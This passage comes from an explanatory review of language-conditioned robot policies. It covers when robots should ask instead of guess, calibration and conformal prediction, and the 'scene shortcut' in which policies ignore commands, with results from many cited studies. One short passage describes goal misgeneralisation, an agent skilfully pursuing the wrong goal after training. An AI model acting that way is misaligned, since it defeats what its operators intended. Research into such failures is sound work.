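- **Adding lower-quality data.** Ai and colleagues trained eight models on laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings or all of them, each with and without metadata. With metadata, performance kept improving as the data grew and their average quality fell. Without metadata, more data could make the policy worse.
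- **Removing variety.** Taking out the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than taking out a random 20%.

The laundry comparison is the most direct evidence that labels stop good and bad demonstrations from conflicting, but it doesn't show that the models trained without labels were averaging the two. π0.7 generates movements by flow matching, which can represent several behaviours at once, so those models may have imitated poor folds some of the time without blending them with good ones, and metadata would help in either case.

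### Limits on precision

A more specific command can break a tie only if the policy can follow it. Chen and colleagues write in their prompt to Gemini that an overly detailed command may be unlike anything in the policy's training, and that the policy then fails to follow it. The training data may contain no labels similar to a long and unusual combination of directions, objects and coordinates.

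The high-level model can also fail to supply the detail. A gripper trace would leave little doubt about the target, but Gemini was poor at producing traces, so the researchers removed them from its options. In one cluttered scene, Gemini combined a precise command with a general one. It first sent the gripper to a position above the banana, then issued the command "grasp the banana", which the policy could follow reliably from there.

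The demonstrations also limit how well a robot can follow a user's choice. A user can tell ElevateHead which family of paths to follow. In Yang's kitchen simulation, the first part of the task that the robot completed matched the user's choice in 95% of successful attempts. In the obstacle simulation, Yang also tried demonstrations in which the starting position always determined the route. The policy then took the requested route, out of two, only 58% of the time, because the demonstrations never showed both routes from the same starting position.

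## When should the robot ask instead of guessing?

When a carrot and a potato fit "move left" equally well, the person knows which one they want, and a robot that can speak could ask. But a question interrupts the person and delays the task, so it has to save more than it costs. Let p be the probability of the most likely task, W the cost of carrying out a wrong task and Q the cost of a question. The robot should ask when

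(1 − p) × W > Q

The left side is the expected loss from guessing, because the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. Suppose a wrong act loses 10 and a question loses 2, measured in the same unit, such as seconds of the person's time. In the earlier examples, the carrot had a probability of 0.89 when it lay alone on the left and 0.45 with the potato beside it.

| Highest task probability | Cost of a wrong act | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of a question | Cheaper choice |
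|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | 1.1 | 2 | Act |
| 0.45 | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.89 | 100 | 11 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.45 | 100 | 55 | 2 | Ask |

The robot should act without asking only if p, the probability that its guess is right, is above 1 − Q/W, where Q is the penalty for asking and W is the penalty for a wrong act. If Q is 2, this threshold is 0.8 when W is 10 and 0.98 when W is 100. The higher penalty might apply if the object on the left were a full glass beside a laptop.

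Mistakes are also less serious when the person is watching and can stop a wrong reach halfway. The penalty for a wrong reach may then be only 3, which makes the average penalty for guessing between the two vegetables 1.65, less than the penalty for asking. Someone who steers a robot with a new motion command every few seconds is often in this position, and a robot that questioned every "move left" would mostly be a nuisance.

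### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that when the robot gives a task 0.89, the person should want that task 89% of the time. Behavioural cloning isn't designed to produce these. A cloned policy's probabilities come from its recordings and their labels, whereas the rule depends on how often people who say "move left" at such a table want the carrot. A policy trained on few recordings with potatoes might give the carrot 0.89 even if most people who give only a direction want the potato. The robot would then move the carrot without asking, and would usually be wrong.

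The robot should decide whether to ask before it moves its arm, or leave its own movements out of the evidence, as some shared-autonomy programs do. Early movements reinforce themselves, so a robot that applied the rule at every step could lose its reason to ask just by moving.

The rule also assumes that one answer settles the matter. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out what happens when it may not. Their simulated robot has just failed at a task. It can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or first ask a person what went wrong. A scripted stand-in for the person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. If p is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected costs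 are

acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and guessing have the same expected cost at p = 0.59, and below that the robot should ask. With perfect answers it should ask whenever p is below 0.70, so unreliable answers make asking less worthwhile. Unreliable answers matter most when mistakes are serious. In the third row of the table above, answers of this quality would raise the expected cost of asking from 2 to 8.65, mostly because one answer in twenty leads to a mistake with a cost of 100. Asking would then be only a little better than guessing, which has an expected cost of 11.

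### Can the robot's confidence be trusted?

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the model how sure it is. Pathak and Krishna tested this on six openly available vision-language models and found that stated confidence did not help predict whether a diagnosis was correct.

The models' willingness to commit to a diagnosis was no more reliable. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, the models chose "cannot be determined" in 78% to 100% of cases when it was the last option listed, but in 0% to 6% when it was the first. The models also asked questions about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as high. They had 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger models may do better, but a designer would need to check.

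One remedy is to compare the threshold with the model's measured accuracy instead of its confidence. Pathak and Krishna measure this accuracy separately for each type of failure, using held-out examples. Another remedy is temperature scaling, which uses such examples to adjust a model's probabilities until they match how often it is right. After this adjustment, one of their image classifiers had an average confidence of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.55. Both remedies need examples with known right answers. For "move left", that means recording what people wanted when they said it.

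### Conformal prediction

A third remedy leaves the probabilities as they are and calibrates the decision based on them. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with a system called KnowNo, which many later methods build on or use for comparison. It works as follows:

1. **List the options.** A language model receives the request and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
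2. **Score them.** The model picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. **Set a threshold in advance.** The researchers collect examples with a known right option and record 1 minus the score that the right option received. With 400 examples and a tolerated error rate of 15%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest of these numbers, q.
4. **Discard the unlikely options.** In a new situation, the program keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

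Suppose q is 0.7, so an option needs a score of at least 0.3 to be kept. With scores of 0.89, 0.05 and 0.06, only the carrot is kept, and the robot acts. With the potato present, both vegetables score 0.45, so both are kept and the robot can ask which one the person means.

This technique is called conformal prediction, and its guarantee comes from a simple ranking argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its number is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The right option therefore survives with probability of at least 341/401, or 85%. (In practice, Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they might have collected.)

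The guarantee holds on average over many situations. A robot could reach 85% overall and still discard the potato every time someone wanted it, if such requests were rare. The guarantee also stops applying if the robot moves to a home where people speak differently or own different things. It extends to completed tasks only if the person answers correctly, the scene description is right and the robot can physically perform every step. In Ren and colleagues' test in an office kitchen, the robot settled on a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

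A robot with a weak language model can still meet its target success rate by asking for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still reached a correct plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the model used in the main experiments. When a real robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, it asked for help in 92% of trials. It succeeded in 74% of trials, close to the target of 75%, while a robot that never asked succeeded in 38%.

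Conformal prediction doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. The same threshold applies whether a wrong guess would make the robot move a carrot or tip over a glass, unless someone sets a lower error rate for the dangerous cases and calibrates them separately.

### Options for a policy that outputs only movements

KnowNo's options are sentences. A policy that outputs seven numbers per time step doesn't produce sentences, so it seems to have nothing to ask about. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address this in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* by sampling ten possible courses of action from the policy and turning each into a sentence.

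A world model first predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a short chunk of movements. The policy then continues from the predicted image, and the two alternate until it is clear where the arm ends up. A VLM describes each predicted outcome, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The program merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above" as an option. A second VLM scores the options against the request, and the program uses conformal prediction to choose which ones to keep.

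At the example table, the list would probably contain a carrot grasp and a potato grasp, since ten draws leave out a task that has a probability of 0.45 only about once in 400 times. A task that has a probability of 0.05 is left out about 60% of the time, so a person who wants something the policy rarely does will often have to choose "none of the above".

The extra option also separates an unclear instruction from an incapable policy:

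- If one course of action survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, the robot asks the person what they meant and rescores the options with the answer.
- If only "none of the above" survives, more words won't help. The robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control, and a small additional network learns from the corrections.

The VLM was often too sure of itself. When all ten samples put a block in the right-hand hole, it tended to accept that outcome for "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", as if nobody were left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore make it list the person's possible intentions first, with a probability for each, and then score the options under each intention:

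P(option | request) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | request)

The possibility that the user is left-handed now gives "none of the above" some probability. This restores the explicit model of the speaker that a cloned policy lacks. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning worked less well because it classified nearly everything as ambiguous and sometimes led the robot to ask almost every time.

On a real arm that had to place a cup in one of two bins, success on unclear instructions rose at each stage:

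| System | Success on 20 unclear instructions |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% |
| VLM chooses among the samples, without calibration | 50% |
| Calibrated choice, with questions | 65% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 80% |

The robot needed human input for about 6% of its time steps on this task, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step, so talking adds very little to the 6% figure. They also assume the imagined outcomes and their descriptions are accurate. If the world model showed the gripper at the carrot when the real arm would go to the potato, the robot would offer the wrong choices.

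### Recognising an unclear request

Other systems check the request and the image directly for ambiguity. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM called AmbResVLM to do this in fixed steps. It lists the objects the request mentions and checks whether it is unclear which objects in the image are meant. If so, it writes a question and uses the answer to mark the intended objects.

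In tests with a policy on a real arm (three tasks, with 20 attempts under each of four conditions), AmbResVLM raised average success from 69.6% to 97.1%. The experiment mainly shows how useful an answer is once the robot has it, not how well the robot judges when to ask. Most of the gain came from three of the twelve combinations of task and condition, in which the user wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as a yellow cup when the original blue cup was also present. The comparison system had no way to learn this and averaged 10%, while AmbResVLM averaged 97%. In the other nine combinations the gap was much smaller, 89% against 97%.

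AmbResVLM was much worse at deciding whether to ask. On photographs of an office and a kitchen, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous requests, but only 48% of the requests it flagged were ambiguous. The dataset was balanced between clear and ambiguous requests, so a robot that always asked would catch every ambiguous request, and about 50% of its questions would be necessary. On F1, which combines these two measures, always asking would score 0.67, while AmbResVLM scored 0.59 and KnowNo 0.60. In a simpler simulated scene, AmbResVLM reached 0.68, barely above always asking. Chisari and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they tested tend to ask unnecessary questions.

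Looking up relevant details before deciding seems to help. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes SG-CoT, a method in which a vision-language model turns the image into a scene graph, a list of objects with their properties and relations, and a language model queries it piece by piece. When told to move the block inside the red bowl, the language model found two red bowls, looked up their contents, and asked whether the person meant the yellow block or the blue one. Its rate of correct decisions fell from 80% to 48% when it received the whole graph at once instead.

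The results below come from simulated tabletops, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. Inner Monologue is an older planner that relies on feedback about the scene.

| What is unclear | SG-CoT noticed | SG-CoT completed the task | Inner Monologue completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects match the description | 77% | 51% | 62% |
| The object is missing | 96% | 86% | 48% |
| A vague word such as "something" | 99% | 98% | 93% |

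Duplicate objects are the hardest case and the one most like the carrot and the potato. Rana and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy the command by picking either of two red blocks, so it can act without detecting the ambiguity.

SG-CoT probably also asks too often. Its overall rate of correct decisions was 80%, lower than the average of the three rows. The trials outside those rows were clear commands, and if all 400 trials count equally, it made the correct decision on only about half of them. It still completed roughly three quarters of the clear commands, so many of the errors were probably needless questions.

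### Looking before asking

Sometimes the robot can find the missing information in its surroundings. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged Spot robot requests such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". The robot didn't know where the barrels were or what would mark one as hazardous. It inspected three candidates, ruled out one that wasn't a barrel, pulled tarps off the other two and read the signs underneath.

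The CLUE system keeps a written record of confirmed facts, hypotheses, ruled-out possibilities and open questions. A language model updates the record after each observation and chooses the next action. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing on the robot's map, the model can widen the search to "backpack" or "bag" and have the robot inspect the results.

In 15 real tasks, each tried once, CLUE succeeded in 13. A robot with step-by-step instructions succeeded in 14, and one that planned from its first map search without checking succeeded in 3. CLUE took longer because it looked around, averaging 223 seconds per task compared with 175 for the robot with instructions. Whether a robot should look around or ask a question depends on how busy the person is.

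In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a robot similarly responds to requests such as "I'm thirsty" by exploring to find suitable cups or drinks. A robot can also avoid asking a question by using sensors it already carries. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, a classifier could identify why an object had slipped from the gripper 99% of the time from force measurements, but no more than 55% of the time from images. Four of the six VLMs began to beat a simple baseline once they received the force data as a few lines of text.

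But looking can only uncover facts about the scene. CLUE, for example, failed on the request "I need something to carry my robot outside", suggesting a packing box instead of a cart. Inspecting the example table wouldn't reveal that the person wants the potato unless there were other evidence, such as a masher beside it.

### Requests that no behaviour satisfies

When a user asks for a banana that isn't there, the robot needs a different response, because every guess is wrong. Hsieh and colleagues trained a VLA to notice such requests and reply in words. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, mixes impossible commands into the training data. Some name a plausible object from a related task, and the model learns to suggest a replacement. For example, if it is told to close a safe when there is only a jar, it should ask whether the user means the jar. Other commands are absurd, such as "open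 the elephant", and the model should decline them.

In nine simulated tasks, the new model detected all the plausible false commands. The paper reports that it also detected 97.8% of the absurd ones, although the paper's results for the individual tasks average 95.6%. The model it was built on detected none of either kind. On valid commands, the new model succeeded 42.7% of the time and the old one 38.7%. This difference is within the margin of error, so learning to challenge false commands did not measurably reduce its success on valid ones. However, alternatives were easy to propose because the scenes were simple and each task had an obvious object to suggest.

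*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles a wider range of defective commands, including ones unsafe or beyond the arm's reach. A VLM outputs either a signal that guides the movement policy or a rejection signal that stops it. In simulation, the robot received one defective command and then five ordinary tasks in unfamiliar wording. The table gives the average number of tasks it completed in a row, with and without the defective command.

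| System | Without the defective command | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| The same policy, with GPT-4o screening commands | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA completed far more tasks than the system with GPT-4o, with or without the defective command. The gap comes mostly from RationalVLA's better understanding of unfamiliar wording. GPT-4o had no special training for handling defective commands, but adding one reduced its system's task completion no more than it reduced RationalVLA's.

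The same is probably true of the tests on a real arm. Song and colleagues report that RationalVLA succeeded 80% of the time after a defective command, while the system with GPT-4o succeeded 8.3% of the time. On separate tasks with unfamiliar wording and no defective command, the success rates were 85% and 16.7%.

Most VLAs have no such training, and their failures can look like refusals. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, gave eight VLAs simulated tasks with contradictory or impossible commands. The robots completed the original task 17 to 56 percentage points less often than with valid commands. But when a robot failed, it had often approached the usual object along much the same path and then fumbled, so it would be wrong to count every failure as a refusal.

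Hou and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to check the command and hold still if something was wrong. The instruction didn't reliably help, and with some models it coincided with worse performance on valid commands. Apparently, either the model has to be trained to object or a separate model has to screen the request.

### How many questions will people accept?

People will tire of a robot that asks in nine trials out of ten, and a tired person may answer carelessly or stop answering. In the ask-or-act rule, Q, the penalty for asking, therefore rises with each question. With Pathak and Krishna's figures, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82 if Q is 1, but only below 0.24 if Q is 6. If Q is 10, it should never ask. A robot could start the day with a threshold near 0.82 and lower it towards 0.24 as it asks more questions.

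The robot should also consider what the person can contribute. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) criticises earlier methods for basing requests mainly on the robot's own competence, uncertainty or risk. People's help can arrive late or rest on a misunderstanding of what the robot can do, so the paper proposes learning when help is useful. Someone at the table can easily say "the potato", but may not know which grip angle would work.

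Too few questions can annoy people as well. *CLARA* (2026), which presents a system that asks targeted questions about vague requests, found that VLMs without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand such requests. In its user study, results matched people's intentions better after the system asked questions. The study evaluated visual results and has not yet been extended to working robots. People who have to stop what they are doing to answer a robot may mind each question more.

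## Does the robot follow the words or the scene?

A robot that asks a question must also act on the answer. If the person says "pick up the potato" but operators nearly always picked up the carrot in similar training scenes, the arm may go to the carrot anyway. The scene prior helps a policy respond sensibly to a vague command like "move left", but it can also override a clear one.

In this failure, known as the scene shortcut, the policy chooses its task from the scene and ignores the command. Ordinary tests rarely reveal it because they pair each scene with the same command as in training, so a policy that ignores the command still performs the correct task.

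### Naming a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, exposed the shortcut by keeping the scene and changing the command. They used LIBERO-Object, a group of ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts a grocery item in a basket. Each task has its own scene with six items, and the robot always picks up the same one in the demonstrations. In the ketchup scene, for example, they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" in the command. The milk was in view, within reach and included in the training data.

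The test covered two VLAs (π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7) and two WAMs (FastWAM and LingBot-VA). It was repeated with the VLAs on a real robot in six scenes.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the old target | Went for the named object | Finished the task with the old target | Finished the task with the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
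| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |

The arm usually did the old task competently, so clumsiness can't explain the result. The WAMs did no better than the VLAs, which suggests that training a policy to predict future video isn't enough to make it follow the command.

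### The name is there, but it rarely decides

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the object's name gets lost inside the network. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to identify the named object from the network's internal activations. For both VLAs, the probes were almost always right. This is a fairly weak test, since the activations came from the positions of the command's words. It shows that the network retains the name, but not that the policy connects it with the right object in the image.

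π0.5 seems to need something like the usual sentence, but the nouns hardly matter in LIBERO-Object scenes. The researchers replaced every object name with a random noun, which could produce a command like "pick up the trophy and place it in the volcano". The policy still put the usual item in the basket in 96.6% of trials, compared with 98.2% for the normal command. An unrelated sentence lowered the rate to 64.9%.

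Jiang and colleagues also used attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different parts of its input, to estimate how much each input contributes to the movement. For π0.5, the command's share was 26% to 28% in LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. In one example, they changed the command's target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The attention from the new target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot grasped.

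Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5 before and after its training on the LIBERO tasks. Its internal representations of the commands clustered by object before the training, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered by scene. They say that none of these measurements establishes a cause, but the change in clustering is a reason to examine the training data.

### What the demonstrations reward

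Behavioural cloning rewards a policy for using the command only as far as the command helps predict the operator's action. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much the command can help, following an earlier paper from the same group. The derivation uses the conditional entropy H(l | o), which is the average number of bits needed to identify the command l after seeing the scene o. It is zero if the scene always determines the command.

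The help that the command gives is the drop in uncertainty about the action a:

I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, l)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is symmetric. It also equals the drop in uncertainty about the command when the action becomes known:

I(a; l | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a)

The last term can't be negative, so

I(a; l | o) ≤ H(l | o)

If the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the operator's action, the best policy has an average loss of H(a | o, l). The best policy that receives only the scene has an average loss of H(a | o). Ignoring the command therefore raises the lowest achievable average loss by at most H(l | o).

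Suppose that 95% of a scene's demonstrations pick up the carrot, 5% pick up the potato, and each task has one command. Then

H(l | o) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

An even split would give 1 bit, and a scene with only one task would give 0. In the 95% case, a policy that ignores the command has a loss of about 0.07 bits on each carrot demonstration and 4.3 bits on each potato demonstration. The average stays low because potato demonstrations are so rare.

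The bound doesn't prove that a policy will ignore the command, because using the command never makes the best achievable loss worse. Xu and colleagues add a plausible but separate assumption that training tends towards the simpler solution, which needs only the image.

The posterior formula doesn't rule out the shortcut. In the ketchup scene, the command "pick up the milk" never occurs with any task, so every product in the formula is zero, and dividing by their sum gives 0/0. The command is almost never the label for a ketchup grasp, but this can't offset a strong scene prior when the posterior is undefined. The demonstrations from that scene don't determine the right response, so the policy's behaviour depends on how it generalises from other scenes.

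Rewording the labels doesn't necessarily help either. Ten phrasings of "put the carrot in the pot" raise H(l | o) without making the action any easier to predict. A motion command such as "move left" can help, because it can distinguish between two demonstrations of the same task in which the operator took different routes. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues' policies responded to directions after training on movement sentences, while those trained on task labels alone hardly did.

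### How far can a policy get without words?

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) state the same bound and test how much the command matters in practice. They trained a VLA twice, once with commands and once with images alone. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa collection, the policy trained on images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time and the one trained with commands succeeded 47.8% of the time.

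On LIBERO, the result depended on the group of tasks:

| LIBERO group | Trained without commands | Trained with commands |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, nearly every scene has a single task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share the same arrangement of objects. A success rate of 9.8% is about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten at random.

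Lian and colleagues also trained on Bridge, which Chen and colleagues used, and on another set of real recordings. The final training error was 0.13 without commands and 0.08 with them. The error without commands was about 60% higher, though Lian and colleagues call the two comparable. Commands seem to help more in these varied recordings than in most of LIBERO, which fits Chen and colleagues' view that their own method depends on Bridge's variety.

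These experiments show that a policy could often manage without the command. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined whether policies trained with commands actually depend on them. They gave these policies an empty command and compared the success rates with those for the normal command.

| Policy | Object, normal | Object, empty | Goal, normal | Goal, empty |
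|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

All four policies depended on the command much more when the scene left the task open. But they differed greatly on LIBERO-Object, where SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, fell from 89.2% to zero. Some of these drops may come from the empty command being unfamiliar rather than from the missing information.

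A policy can also need a command without following its meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Commands that recall a place

A robot can go to the wrong object for reasons other than ignoring the command. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They either named a different object and left the scene unchanged, or kept the command and swapped the named object with another one.

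When the command named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to where the scene's original task began, which is the scene shortcut. The three π-family models mostly went to where the newly named object had been during training, even though something else might be there now. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. The π models use the command to recall a location rather than to find the object in the image.

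Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually went for the scene's old target. Both findings could be right if the old target often stood in the remembered place of the named object. Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the arm approached, so a move to that place would have counted as a move to the old target. The two π0.5 policies may also have been trained differently, and Zhang and colleagues' figures for a newly named object come from only five pairs of scene and command.

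π0.5 also seemed to locate moved objects better than its movements suggested. Its attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, while the arm mostly went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues tested why by blocking connections inside the network. The command can affect π0.5's movements indirectly, when the part that processes images reads it, or directly, when the part that produces movements reads it.

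| Connection blocked | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| From the command to the image part | 0 |
| From the command to the movement part | 64 |

The indirect route apparently helps the arm find the object, while the direct route pulls it towards the remembered place. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so training on them does little to favor one over the other.

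### Several rules that fit the same demonstrations

In LIBERO-Object, a policy could reproduce the demonstrations by following any of three rules. They lead to different objects only when the scene or the command changes:

| Rule | Familiar scene and command | Another object named | Named object moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where this scene's task took place | Right object | Old target | Old place |
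| Go where the named object used to be | Right object | Remembered place of the named object | Old place |
| Find the named object in the image | Right object | Named object | New place |

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described this general problem as underspecification in machine learning. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind but behave differently in other conditions. They found such differences even between models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Here the training is underspecified. The command "Pick up the milk" is clear, but the ketchup scene's demonstrations don't determine whether the policy should act on it.

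When the training data fit both the words and the scene, the choice of model can determine which one the robot follows. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. At test time they swapped the angles, so the command indicated one task and the viewpoint the other. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint, but it often did when the researchers replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, the one used in π0. The result doesn't depend on the model alone, however, since SmolVLA was among the policies that followed the scene in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

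In a related failure called goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a 2022 example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and often missed it.

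GR00T's 90.9% success with the wrong grocery item is similar, because the reach, grasp and placement all still work. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. A cloned policy only copies actions, so its "goal" is shorthand for the object its movements lead to.

### Scenes with several tasks

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations that the scene alone can't explain. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark of this kind with 75 tasks in six scenes. Four of the scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4. With equal numbers of demonstrations for each task, the average uncertainty about the task once the scene is known is

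(64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4 = 3.78 bits

The corresponding figure for LIBERO is 0.88 bits, of which LIBERO-Goal contributes 0.83. Using the command could therefore help much more in RoboFollow.

The table gives π0.5's intent scores, which measure whether the robot attempts what the command asks for, even if it fumbles. They come from tasks about spatial relations ("to the left of") and object properties (colour, size and shape).

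| Test | Spatial relations | Object properties |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Training conditions, empty command | 16.0% | 16.6% |
| Objects swapped | 45.5% | 77.5% |
| New combinations of familiar words | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| Both changes | 44.9% | 34.2% |

The first two rows suggest that the design works, because π0.5 can no longer choose the task from the scene. But its scores fall when the objects move or the words form new combinations, so it may have learned to treat each command as a label for a memorised behaviour. Because Guo and colleagues don't compare this policy with one trained on single-task scenes, their results don't show how much the extra tasks improved its response to commands.

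More varied wording helped somewhat. On the object-property tasks, training with five phrasings of each command instead of one raised the score from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the words were new. With new words in a familiar layout, the score stayed at about 32%.

### Changing how the policy learns

Other remedies keep the existing demonstrations and change the training. Gerigk and colleagues propose *task scrubbing*, which trains a small classifier alongside the policy to identify the task from the policy's image features alone. The classifier's training signal also reaches the image-processing part of the network, but with the sign reversed, so that part learns to make the task harder to identify. The features that reveal the task keep changing, which makes the command the more reliable guide. Gerigk and colleagues report that scrubbing made several VLAs more robust in simulation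 and on real robots, and often eliminated the shortcut.

LangForce trains one network to predict actions both with and without the command, and adds a term to the objective based on this ratio:

log [p(a | o, l) / p(a | o)] = log p(l | o, a) − log p(l | o)

The left side is large when the command makes an action much more likely than the scene alone does. By Bayes' rule, that is the same as the action revealing something about the command that the scene doesn't. The measured gains over the policy it extends were:

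| Test | Original policy | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks in simulated Bridge-like scenes | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| 24 RoboCasa tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Picking a named vegetable, real arm | 59.2% | 80.8% |

In the first row, a change to the network's design without the new objective reached 57.5%, so most of the gain comes from the objective. The vegetable test checks most directly for the scene shortcut, because the demonstrations for all four vegetables came from the same scene. But the benefit didn't carry over to RoboFollow. On new combinations of words, Guo and colleagues measured an intent score of 18.6% with LangForce and 31.1% for a comparable policy without it.

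APT first trains its action expert, the part of the network that generates movements, to learn p(a | o) from images and actions without the command. It then adds the command and trains the whole policy. Once the action expert predicts as well as it can from the scene, it can improve only by using the command. The bound still applies, so the command can't improve predictions in a scene that always has the same task. APT's large and varied pretraining data may matter as much as the order of training.

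The clearest evidence for APT comes from a simulated pick-and-place test in which the researchers trained the same design with and without the first stage:

| What was new in the test | Without the first stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 88% | 98% |
| Object to pick up | 56% | 84% |
| Container | 66% | 92% |
| Object and surroundings | 34% | 58% |

The comparison with π0.5 is less settled. Both Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested APT on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed commands and layouts. These are the average success rates on the three groups of tasks that both studies report:

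| Change | Tested by | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another object named | Xu and colleagues | 1% | 33% |
| Another object named | Zhang and colleagues | 30% | 31% |
| Objects swapped | Xu and colleagues | 25% | 32% |
| Objects swapped | Zhang and colleagues | 32% | 19% |

The studies report roughly similar figures for APT when the command names another object, but very different figures for π0.5, and nearly all of APT's advantage depends on which π0.5 figure is right. Differences in how each group prepared π0.5 may explain the disagreement.

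### Would a remedy weaken gap-filling?

All of these remedies make a policy rely less on the scene alone or more on the command, and the scene leads the policy to lower the gripper to the carrot after "move left". Their tests use commands that name a task, so they don't show how the remedies would change a policy's response to a bare direction, though the formula gives some idea.

In the example with the carrot and the cube, "move left" raised the carrot from 0.5 to 0.89. Suppose more varied demonstrations made grasping the carrot, grasping the cube and returning to rest equally common. With the same label chances, the carrot's posterior would be

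0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 0.71

With a flatter prior, the arm would still usually go to the carrot, and it would still descend on the way because a grasp requires it. The change would mainly affect which task the policy picks. More often, the top tasks would be almost equally likely, and a robot that can speak could ask which one the person meant.

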